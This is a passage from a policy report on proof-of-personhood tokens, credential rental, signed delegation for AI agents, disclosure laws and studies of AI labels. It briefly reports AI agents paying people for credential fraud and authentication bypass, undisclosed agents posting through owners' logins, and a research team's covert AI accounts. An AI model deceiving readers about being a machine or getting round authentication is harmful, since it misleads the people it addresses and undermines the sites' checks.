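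- The browser computes 2 × 5³ = 250, which leaves a remainder of 19, and sends 19.
- The issuer signs by computing 19⁷, which leaves 13, and sends 13 back.
- The browser removes the disguise by finding the number that leaves 13 when multiplied by 5. That number is 29, the signature.
- Anyone can check the signature by computing 29³, which leaves 2, the original token.

The issuer has seen only 19 and 13, so it can't recognize 2 or 29 when they appear on a website. Real issuers use numbers hundreds of digits long.

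When the browser first contacts a participating site, the site lists the issuers it accepts and the browser responds with a token. The site checks the signature, confirms that the token hasn't been used there before, and starts a session. The person can then read the site for a limited time and at a limited speed. Neither the wallet nor the issuer takes part in the visit. At the end of the period, the issuer changes its key and any unused tokens expire.

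Publishers must get a similar badge for their sites. It shows that a person vouched for the site's domain name, but a machine could still have written every page.

### The bound and its missing condition

The number of separate sessions that one person can open on a site in one period, *N*, is at most the sum of the quotas of all the issuers that the site accepts:

*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + …

Suppose one issuer gives each person three tokens and another gives each person two. A person can appear as up to five visitors on a site that accepts tokens from both issuers, and as up to two on a site that accepts only the second issuer's tokens. Someone who rented the tokens of 200 people could appear as up to 1,000 visitors on the first site and up to 400 on the second.

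Real quotas would have to be much larger, because visits to every site use tokens from the same supply. A person who opens 20 sites a day needs 600 tokens a month. They could use all 600 on one site and look like 600 visitors there. Porcelli acknowledges that an issuer would set *k* well above what reading requires, so for now the formula sets a firm but loose limit.

A limit on sessions doesn't automatically limit accounts. If a forum with a limit of five asked for a token only when someone opened an account, one person could open five accounts this month and five more the next. The forum could hold that person to five working accounts by requiring a fresh token each month to keep each one active. But the tokens themselves don't let a site recognize a returning visitor, and Porcelli leaves comments and votes to a later version with a separate pseudonym for each site.

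The bound holds only if issuers are honest and each person has only one pseudonym with each issuer. Current wallets don't enforce the second condition. The Commission's design requires wallets to let users hold several pseudonyms at one service and delete them, and it doesn't tie a pseudonym to the PID. Someone with a quota of three can collect three tokens, delete the pseudonym, create another and collect three more. After ten rounds, each with one wallet check, they have 30 tokens. A person with more than one wallet can also have a separate pseudonym in each.

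There are good reasons to let users hold several pseudonyms with one service. Mayrhofer and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep family purchases and business orders in separate Amazon accounts. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) says in *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)* that wallets must let people create and manage their own pseudonyms, and that services can't refuse these unless the law requires identification. A rate-limited pseudonym would have to allow several identities but not an unlimited number.

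The issuer could count PIDs instead of pseudonyms, since it receives the signed record each time. But this would rely on the traceability the design otherwise tries to avoid. It would also fail if wallets held many copies of a PID and showed each copy only once, a privacy measure the Commission has discussed.

In the final version that Porcelli envisions, wallets would prove possession of a PID without showing it and derive a new pseudonym for each site and period. There would be no issuer or tokens, and each person would count as one visitor per site. Published specifications don't yet support this. The main proof system can confirm in under a second on a phone that a credential is valid, but it reveals at least one of its details and can't produce a pseudonym.

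Privacy advocates could also keep the first version from starting. The digital rights group epicenter.works (2026) warned that missing specifications for pseudonyms might mean that no wallet could be formally certified. It suggested that member states consider registering only organizations with a legal duty to identify their users. Such a rule is meant to protect anonymity, but it could exclude issuers of anonymous tokens because they have no such duty.

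### What a renter gives up

Porcelli treats delegation as a feature. A person may let a program visit sites within their quota, and the sites can't tell the program from the person, or a delegated token from a rented or stolen one. Rental is limited only because everything a renter sells comes out of their own quota, so someone who has five tokens and rents out three has two left. If a buyer's program breaks a site's speed limit and loses its session, starting again uses another token.

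With a quota of one per site, the renter gives up their only place on that site until the next period. Porcelli says this means "there is nothing to sell but oneself." Giving up that place is a real sacrifice only for someone who uses the site.

Suppose a place on a forum is worth $8 a month to one verified person and nothing to another. The first will want more than $8 a month to rent it out, while the second will accept any price that covers the trouble and risk. A buyer who needs 1,000 people can look for those who will accept the least, so the average person's loss hardly matters. Many people may have little to lose. In the South Korean surveys mentioned earlier, only 8.2% of people had ever commented on a news article, so more than nine in ten could have rented out their right to comment without giving up anything they had used.

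Separate quotas for each site make selling even easier. Someone who posts every day on a football forum can rent out their place on a political forum and keep their place on the football one. Today's version has a similar weakness because a stored token works once at every site that accepts its issuer. The owner could use a token on one site and sell a copy for use on another, although the two sites could then link those visits.

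Porcelli cites a study by Pulak Mehta of a marketplace where AI agents offer people a median of $25 for tasks, including credential fraud and getting around authentication. The study doesn't give a price for a month's use of a credential, but it suggests that AI agents can already find people willing to sell this kind of help.

Porcelli mentions two deterrents that have not been implemented. One reveals the owner of a set of tokens if someone uses more than the allowed number on one site, so it misses renters who stay within the limit. The other lets the buyer steal the seller's secret, so a seller who helps redeem a token risks losing control of their identity. This might deter people from dealing with strangers, but it would do little to stop supporters who trust the organizer, as some of Druking's followers may have done.

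In the design by Mayrhofer and colleagues, anyone who hands over their secret *s* takes a similar risk, because whoever has it can recompute all of that person's pseudonyms and discover their accounts elsewhere, including past ones. But a renter can avoid this by keeping the phone and approving the buyer's requests on it.

### Earlier estimates of what a fake crowd would cost

*Trollthrottle*, the 2020 proposal whose daily limit the section on South Korea describes, would make people who comment online give up more if they rented out their allowance. It counts a person's comments across all participating sites, so someone who rents out their allowance on a political site can't comment on a football site.

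Each comment carries an anonymous signature tied to the date and a number from 1 to the daily limit, τ. If someone uses the same number twice in a day, the two signatures produce the same code and the site discards the extra comment. Comments with different numbers can't be linked, even if several sites work together. A public record of the signatures enforces the limit across sites and lets people prove that a site has withheld their comment.

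An operator who wants to post *n* comments in a day needs the identities of

*n* / τ

people, rounded up. With a limit of 20, a thousand comments require 50 people. The researchers estimated the computing cost at about $1.20 for a newspaper's daily comments and $3.60 for all of Reddit's, so expense is not the main obstacle. But people who never comment anywhere still give up nothing by selling.

Mukherjee, Schmitt and their co-authors (2023) tried to estimate what the people would cost. They describe a "Ghost Trilemma", the claim that no fully decentralized system can simultaneously verify that a user is human, is where they say they are, and isn't sharing or faking credentials. Their design therefore relies on a trusted third party. Users bring a code mailed to their home to a chain store, where an employee checks their documents and either scans a fingerprint or marks their skin with ink.

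The modeled attack matches the Internet Research Agency's output of 10.4 million tweets over two years, or about 433,000 a month. The model assumes that each account can post 70 times a month, so the operator needs about 6,200 accounts. In one scenario, 6,200 real people each lend one account and keep another for themselves. At $1,000 for each weekly verification, this costs about $25 million a month. In another, 3,100 people use false identities and devote both of their accounts to the campaign, which costs $16 million to $18 million.

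These amounts are 13 to 20 times the $1.25 million a month that the agency reportedly spent on operations. Even so, the researchers concluded that a well-funded state could afford them.

The $25 million estimate is probably much too high, because it is based on a short store visit costing about as much as an average American's weekly wage. At $25 a visit, the same 6,200 people would cost $620,000 a month, about half of what the agency was already spending. If each account also posted 300 times a month, or about ten times a day, 1,445 people would be enough. The monthly cost would then be about $145,000, more than 99% below the original estimate, though such busy accounts would be easier to notice.

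### Tracing renters without tracing everyone

If renting is cheap, authorities could try to deter it by identifying the people who do it. Porcelli's design prevents this because the issuer knows which pseudonyms collected tokens but not where the tokens are used, while a site receives the tokens without learning the pseudonyms. A site that discovers a rented session therefore can't tell the issuer whose it was. The issuer can refuse further tokens only if it notices a suspicious pattern of requests, and tokens already issued work until the period ends.

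A hidden mark in each token would close this gap, since the issuer could use it to look up the token's owner. But nobody knows in advance who will become a renter, so every token would need a mark, and the issuer and the sites could then reconstruct what every honest person had read.

The main privacy concern is that a person's wallet transactions could be linked. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025) that this would allow someone to build a profile of the person and use it against them, with possibly serious consequences. AEPD adds that a service and an issuer could combine their records to infer things that neither knows alone. For example, someone might use the same wallet for an anonymous age check and for a service that requires their full name.

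Governments can misuse such links too. Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* that no technical barrier prevents Estonia's government from using the country's digital identity system however it likes, even illegally. They fear that governments will respond to AI-driven disinformation by building centralized identity systems that themselves endanger democracy. Porcelli's design limits surveillance, but the state could still stop a person from getting new tokens by revoking their PID.

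Tracing has already caused a dispute over the EU wallet. The group epicenter.works, in *eIDAS: building trust or invading privacy*, objected to a proposed "Pseudonym Provider" that could connect pseudonyms with real identities. The news site netzpolitik.org, in *EUDI wallet: a wallet full of loopholes*, quoted a critic who said the 2024 drafts contained a backdoor that would let law enforcement trace every pseudonym to a real person. The Commission had removed the rule book on pseudonyms from public view and told the site that experts from the member states would develop it further before publication.

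The argument for letting police trace pseudonyms is that anonymity protects people who rent out their credentials as well as honest users. They help to deceive others, and have little reason to refuse if nobody can identify them. The risk of getting caught would raise the rental price *r*, because sellers would want to be paid for it. A court could approve each request, so that police could trace a single pseudonym without watching everyone.

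Court approval would limit how often police traced accounts, but a hacker or a later government could still abuse the ability to trace everybody. Tracing an account to a particular woman also wouldn't show whether she rented it out, delegated it to her own assistant or lost it to a thief. To prove that she rented it out, police need evidence of a deal, such as a payment or a message. In Moldova, police found both without a traceable credential. Looking for such evidence works less well when supporters lend their accounts for free, because there are no payments to find.

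Anonymous credentials can also let a site limit users' activity or block a particular malicious user without identifying or tracking anyone, according to Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites. If people used a separate pseudonym for each site, a renter blocked by one site would lose access to it but remain anonymous.

How long a block lasts depends on the pseudonym. In Porcelli's final version, the pseudonym changes every period, so a blocked renter can come back in the next one. The formula from Mayrhofer and colleagues contains no date, so a block could last as long as the person keeps the same *s*. But the site could also collect years of an honest person's posts under a single pseudonym, and people often reveal who they are in what they write.

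## Signed delegation and disclosure of agent posts

A site that accepts Porcelli's tokens can't tell a visitor from the visitor's software. Other designers want the software to identify itself and prove whom it works for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed version called authenticated delegation, which would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. But the service still couldn't tell an agent from its owner if the agent used the owner's ordinary login and offered no such proof.

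### Following one post

South and colleagues' design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". A company acting as an OpenID provider checks who the user is and issues a token, a signed record that other services can verify. The design uses three tokens. The user ID token is the one people already use for everyday logins. The agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The delegation token, which the user signs, states what the agent may do and for how long.

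Suppose the shopkeeper from the first section wants her assistant to answer customers on a local forum until Friday evening.

1. She logs in with the OpenID provider, which issues her user ID token.
2. She registers the assistant with the provider, or the company that runs the assistant does so in the background. The assistant now has an agent ID token.
3. She signs a delegation token that lets the assistant reply in her shop's thread, but not start threads or vote. It expires at 6 p.m. on Friday.
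4. On Wednesday a customer asks about a delivery. The assistant writes a reply and submits it with the tokens.
5. The forum checks the signatures, the expiry time and whether she has withdrawn her permission. It confirms that the permission covers replies in this thread, then publishes the post.

The delegation token has roughly this form:

*D* = Sign(H(*U*), H(*A*), scope, expiry)

Here *U* and *A* are the user and agent ID tokens, and H is a function that turns a record into a short fingerprint. If someone attaches the shopkeeper's permission to a different agent, the fingerprint of *A* no longer matches and the forum rejects the post.

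This meets the standard for delegation in *Delegation Rights* better than World's AgentKit does, because the shopkeeper can limit or withdraw the permission. It also helps when something goes wrong. South and colleagues cite a case in which a judge held Air Canada responsible for information from its chatbot. With a signed delegation, a customer wouldn't have to argue over whether an agent had merely appeared to act for someone.

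The limits work best when a machine can check them, as it can with "may write in this thread" but not with "don't say anything I'd disagree with." South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate the user's instructions into precise rules for the user to review. The user may miss a mistake in the translation, and the forum still has to enforce the rules.

The shopkeeper had authorized a type of action, not the specific reply about the delivery, which she never saw. The system could ask her to approve sensitive posts, but South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them.

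The tokens don't limit how many accounts one person can have either. A user ID token can be based on just an email account, so one person could obtain several tokens. South and colleagues suggest combining delegation with a personhood credential, which would restore the per-person cap, but a buyer could still rent many people's credentials.

An OpenID provider that handles every login can also track a person's agents from service to service, which weakens that person's privacy. South and colleagues suggest using a different pseudonym for each service as one remedy, though this adds complexity.

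### Which software, which credential, which person

Other proposals are narrower. Web Bot Auth, for example, identifies only the software's operator. An operator publishes a public key on its website and signs each request with the matching private key. The receiving site fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then recognize, limit or block that operator's traffic. Sites have mostly relied on IP addresses, which change hands, and on the user-agent header, a line of text that any program can fake.

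Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that a valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at a certain web address signed the message. It doesn't show that the operator is honest or that any user authorized the request. By default, it also doesn't cover the text of a post. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that a signature covers the body of a request only if the agent adds a separate fingerprint of it, which most bots don't need because they only read pages.

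Web Bot Auth is nevertheless the furthest along. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and checks the signatures across its network. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Google signs some of its own. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, set up a working group in October 2025. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on September 1, 2026, five months after its deadline for submitting a finished specification for approval.

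When an agent works for a member of the public, the signature usually comes from the company that hosts it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* calls these "signed agents". A site can tell which company's agents sent a request, but not which customer was behind it, so blocking one abuser means blocking all of that company's agents. In November 2026 Cloudflare introduced a partial fix, the "Hashed User ID". It lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). Presumably, someone with five accounts at the hosting company would have five IDs. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take agent identity to standards bodies, but didn't name its members.

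A site that needs to know something about the person behind an agent can ask for a credential. Buchner and Louie's *x401* describes an exchange in which an agent requests a page and the site replies with the kind of proof it requires, such as proof of personhood, country of residence or membership of a profession. The agent passes the request to its owner's wallet, receives the proof and requests the page again with it. The site includes a fresh random value in its request for proof, so an agent can't simply reuse an old proof.

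The agent can also exchange the proof for a short-lived token that works on later visits. This is convenient, but one approval by the owner can then cover several actions. The identity company Proof launched version 0.1.0 of the protocol on June 25, 2026, according to Forkast, and its *x401* page still lists it as in active development. Proof plans to submit the protocol to a working group at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards.

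*Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, 2026) addresses cases in which one agent passes work to another. *AI Identity* had found no deployed standard that could verify a chain of such delegations. In Zagarella's draft, an identified person passes a live biometric check when the chain begins, and an issuer signs a record of the check. Every later link must preserve a reference to that record. A service must reject the action if the record is missing, out of date or revoked.

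The biometric check happens when the person grants the authority, not when an agent acts on it. The shopkeeper could pass it on Monday and be asleep when the fifth agent in the chain posts on Wednesday. A paid accomplice could pass it too, but investigators with the right authorization could later identify that person, which might deter some renters for the reasons given in the last section. No IETF working group has adopted the draft, which expires on February 25, 2027.

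| Proposal | What a valid proof shows | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | A user gave this agent permission for this kind of action until a set time | Research proposal |
| Web Bot Auth | The request came from software that holds this operator's key | In use; an IETF working group draft |
| x401 | The agent obtained the credential that the site asked for | Early draft, version 0.1.0 |
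| Verified human root | A live, identified person started the chain of permissions | One author's draft, with no working group |

### The agent that uses its owner's login

The shopkeeper could skip these steps by giving an agent control of the browser on her laptop, where she is already logged in to the forum. The agent would use her password and internet connection. The forum would receive a post from her account with no tokens attached, just as it does when she types a post herself.

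None of the four proposals deals with this case. The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes both end-user authentication and techniques for telling undeclared bots from people. Meunier and Major write that their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognize them. Zagarella leaves out delegation chains that were never presented as starting with a human. Cloudflare's November paper mostly concerns agents that run on remote computers and treats those on a user's own machine separately.

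A site could use x401 to require proof of personhood from everyone who posts. That would block a bot with no credential, but the shopkeeper's agent could get genuine proof from her wallet.

### Would honest disclosure make silence suspicious?

Adler and colleagues hoped that once honest people disclose their agents, failing to disclose would look suspicious. Economists call this argument "unraveling". Suppose every used car has an inspection report that its seller can show or hide. Sellers with excellent reports show them, so buyers assume that the remaining cars are worse. Sellers of good cars then have to show theirs too, and this continues until only the sellers of the worst cars hide their reports.

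Agents have reasons to identify themselves. Slides from an IETF meeting argued that sites treat agents as "guilty by association" because so much automation is abusive. The agents' users want to get things done, and sites want those users' business. An agent that identifies itself can ask for better treatment, as Exa's visitors do when they register for free searches.

Unraveling works for used cars because buyers know that every seller has a report. On a forum, most people who stay silent have no agent to disclose. Let *h* be the number of posts that people write by hand, *a* the number that agents write, and *d* the share of agent posts that carry a disclosure. The probability that a silent post came from an agent is

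*a*(1 − *d*) / (*h* + *a*(1 − *d*))

As more agents disclose, a post without a disclosure becomes less likely to come from an agent. Suppose a forum has 800 posts that people wrote themselves and 200 written by agents. If no agent discloses, 20% of the posts without a disclosure come from agents. If 90% of the agents' posts carry a disclosure, agents wrote only 20 of the 820 posts without one, or about 2.4%. Those 20 may well be the most deceptive of the 200, but a moderator who removed every post without a disclosure to get rid of them would also delete 800 human posts.

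Meunier and Major similarly conclude that, because most web requests have no signature, a missing one isn't evidence that the sender is a machine, a human or someone trying to hide.

Few people browse from a data center, although some connect through company networks or privacy services, so a site has better grounds to ask a browser running there for a signature. The case for asking is weakest when an agent runs on its owner's laptop, which is also the easiest setup for someone who rents out an account.

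A forum could try to make silence informative by having people prove that they are posting by hand. If three-quarters of the human posts in the example carried such proof, 200 silent human posts would remain, and agents would account for about 9% of the silent posts. If 99% carried it, only eight would remain, and agents would account for about 71%. Silence would then be suspicious, but almost everyone would have to submit to checks, and the few who couldn't or wouldn't would be suspected along with the agents. Someone could also pass a face check and then paste in text from a chatbot.

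Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) warns that a system for proving something can become a system for requiring it. It also says that some operators avoid identifying their software because they expect sites to block them, some because they want anonymity, and some because they are acting for ordinary users. Only some of these operators are doing anything wrong. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose letting sites sort and limit bots without tying a request to a specific sender, which would remove the wish for anonymity as a reason not to disclose.

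Signed delegation and disclosure wouldn't change the incentives of a covert campaign, which needs its accounts to look independent. Even the Zurich team, which had only scientific aims, kept its AI accounts secret.

### California's bot law

Laws can also penalize people for not disclosing a bot. California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001, passed in 2018 and took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law applies to sites with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States.

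Whether the law covers a real person's account depends on how much the agent does. The law defines a bot as an account on which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. If the agent does nearly everything, the account could qualify even though it belongs to a verified human. But if the agent posts 40 political messages a day and the owner adds 20 family photographs by hand, a third of the posts are the owner's, and it would be hard to call the account a bot. The owner could also argue that every post results from a person, because a person told the agent what to do.

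Prosecutors would also have to prove intent to deceive. The law doesn't set its own fines or require platforms to look for violations, so enforcement depends largely on general consumer law and the state's attorney general. No prominent case has tested the law against a personal account run by an agent. California's 2026 law on public comments, described earlier, covers more personal use because how often someone participates is a factor, but it applies only to contact with government.

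### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most of the burden on companies. Article 50 has three requirements that could affect posts by agents. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider (the company that develops it) must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text on matters of public interest must disclose the use of AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

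Article 50 began to apply on August 2, 2026. The amendment passed that year gave providers of generative systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add the detectable marks.

The duty to disclose published text doesn't apply to most of the people discussed here, because the Act doesn't cover personal, non-professional use. A retired teacher who lets an agent argue about immigration from her own account has no duty to label its posts. Someone who is paid to post might count as a professional user, but could try to avoid the duty by claiming to have read each message and taken responsibility for it. InfoLider's recruits, who used ChatGPT and published under their own accounts, could have made that claim if Moldova had been in the EU.

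Providers have broader duties. A company that sells an agent for social media has to consider the people who will read its replies, whoever owns the account. But a user can remove a hidden mark from text by rewording the message, or avoid it by running a model on their own computer that adds no mark. The Act also exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote.

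Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. National authorities have had the power to impose them for only four months, so it is too early to judge how they will treat an agent on a personal account.

### What platforms ask of automated accounts

Platform rules apply to individuals more directly. X has long told developers to disclose that an account is a bot and who is responsible for it, and it offers a label that links the bot to its manager's account. It also forbids people to automate the site with scripts instead of its official API. On a plain reading, an agent that posts through its owner's browser breaks that rule, even if its posts are true and the owner agrees with them.

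In March 2026, Reddit announced that it would label accounts that use permitted automation and ask accounts that behave suspiciously to show that a human is behind them. It doesn't ban AI-written posts across the site, but individual forums can. A verified person whose agent does the posting could pass Reddit's check, since the account does have a human behind it.

Meta and TikTok ask users to label realistic AI-generated video and audio, and TikTok's rule also covers images. Neither applies its rule to ordinary text. Their rules against fake accounts and coordinated deception can still cover an AI-written campaign, but they address what the accounts pretend to be and how they work together.

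It is hard to tell how well platforms enforce these rules against a single person's account. Reddit hid most of the Zurich team's accounts, but those were new accounts with invented owners. An agent that takes over a ten-year-old account with real friends and a normal posting history is much harder to notice. Platforms publish how many accounts they remove, but there is no way to tell from those counts how many they miss.

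### What a label does to the message and its author

Disclosure is useful only if it changes how readers respond. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model wrote it, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they found the message or whether they would share it.

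The result is consistent with the argument that the strength of a case doesn't depend on who makes it. But it doesn't establish what would happen on social media, because participants read a single message attributed to an "expert", with no profile, replies or rival accounts. Labeling an account as a bot may also give readers different information than labeling one text, because it affects how many people they think agree.

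Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made, Because They Assume Full AI Automation*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling the headline false. Readers of the AI label tended to assume that no human had supervised the work.

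The author's reputation seems to suffer more consistently. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that people trusted others less after they disclosed using AI. Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. It fell further when someone else exposed the use, so hiding AI use protects a person's reputation only if nobody finds out.

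The effect of a disclosure on trust may also depend on what other people disclose. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which participants judged Airbnb hosts by their profiles. When participants thought AI had written all the profiles, they trusted the hosts about as much as when they thought people had written them. They distrusted hosts with AI-written profiles only when they believed that AI had written some profiles and people had written others. A forum with a few labeled agents among many people is a similar mixture, so those who use labels may lose the most trust while labels are still rare.

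Together, these experiments only weakly support the hope that labels will make propaganda less effective. They suggest that a label may do more harm to a shopkeeper who wants customers to trust her than to a campaign that only needs its argument to be persuasive.

### From spell-check to full autonomy

People who need help to write are among those most likely to be harmed by a disclosure rule. Someone who types with an eye-tracker may give an assistant six words and have it write the paragraph. An immigrant may write a complaint in Spanish and have software turn it into formal English. If they had to label the result, readers might trust them less, and the label could reveal a disability or a lack of fluency they had reason to keep private.

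Using text detectors to enforce disclosure would wrongly penalize some people who write in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native test-takers. On average, the detectors misclassified about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have changed since then, but a forum would still need to test one on writing by its own second-language users before adopting it.

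Behavioral checks can cause similar problems. Cloudflare points out that bot detection relies on patterns in how people use a keyboard, screen and browser, and that people who use screen readers may not follow those patterns.

A single label also covers very different amounts of help:

| What the software does | What the account holder does | Did the holder approve this text? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling | Writes the post | Yes |
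| Translates | Writes the post in another language | Yes, as far as they can judge the translation |
| Drafts from notes | Supplies the point, reads the draft and posts it | Yes |
| Drafts and posts on set topics | Gives instructions in advance | No |
| Chooses the topics, writes and posts | Leaves the agent running | No |

California's law applies based on how much of an account's activity is automatic. The AI Act exempts standard editing, and its rule for published text depends on whether a human reviewed it. The AI Act's review test is better for a reader who wants to know whether a person meant what a post says. Under that test, the eye-tracker user and the immigrant are treated the same as someone who types every word, while the retired teacher's unattended agent is not.

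Altay and Gilardi's finding suggests that more specific labels would also be fairer, since readers assumed the worst about a vague one. A forum could distinguish "Maria approved this post" from "Maria's assistant posted this under her standing instructions". A delegation token already records standing permission, and a signature tied to the exact text, like the signal in World's proofs, could record approval. But signing would add a step to every post for the eye-tracker user.
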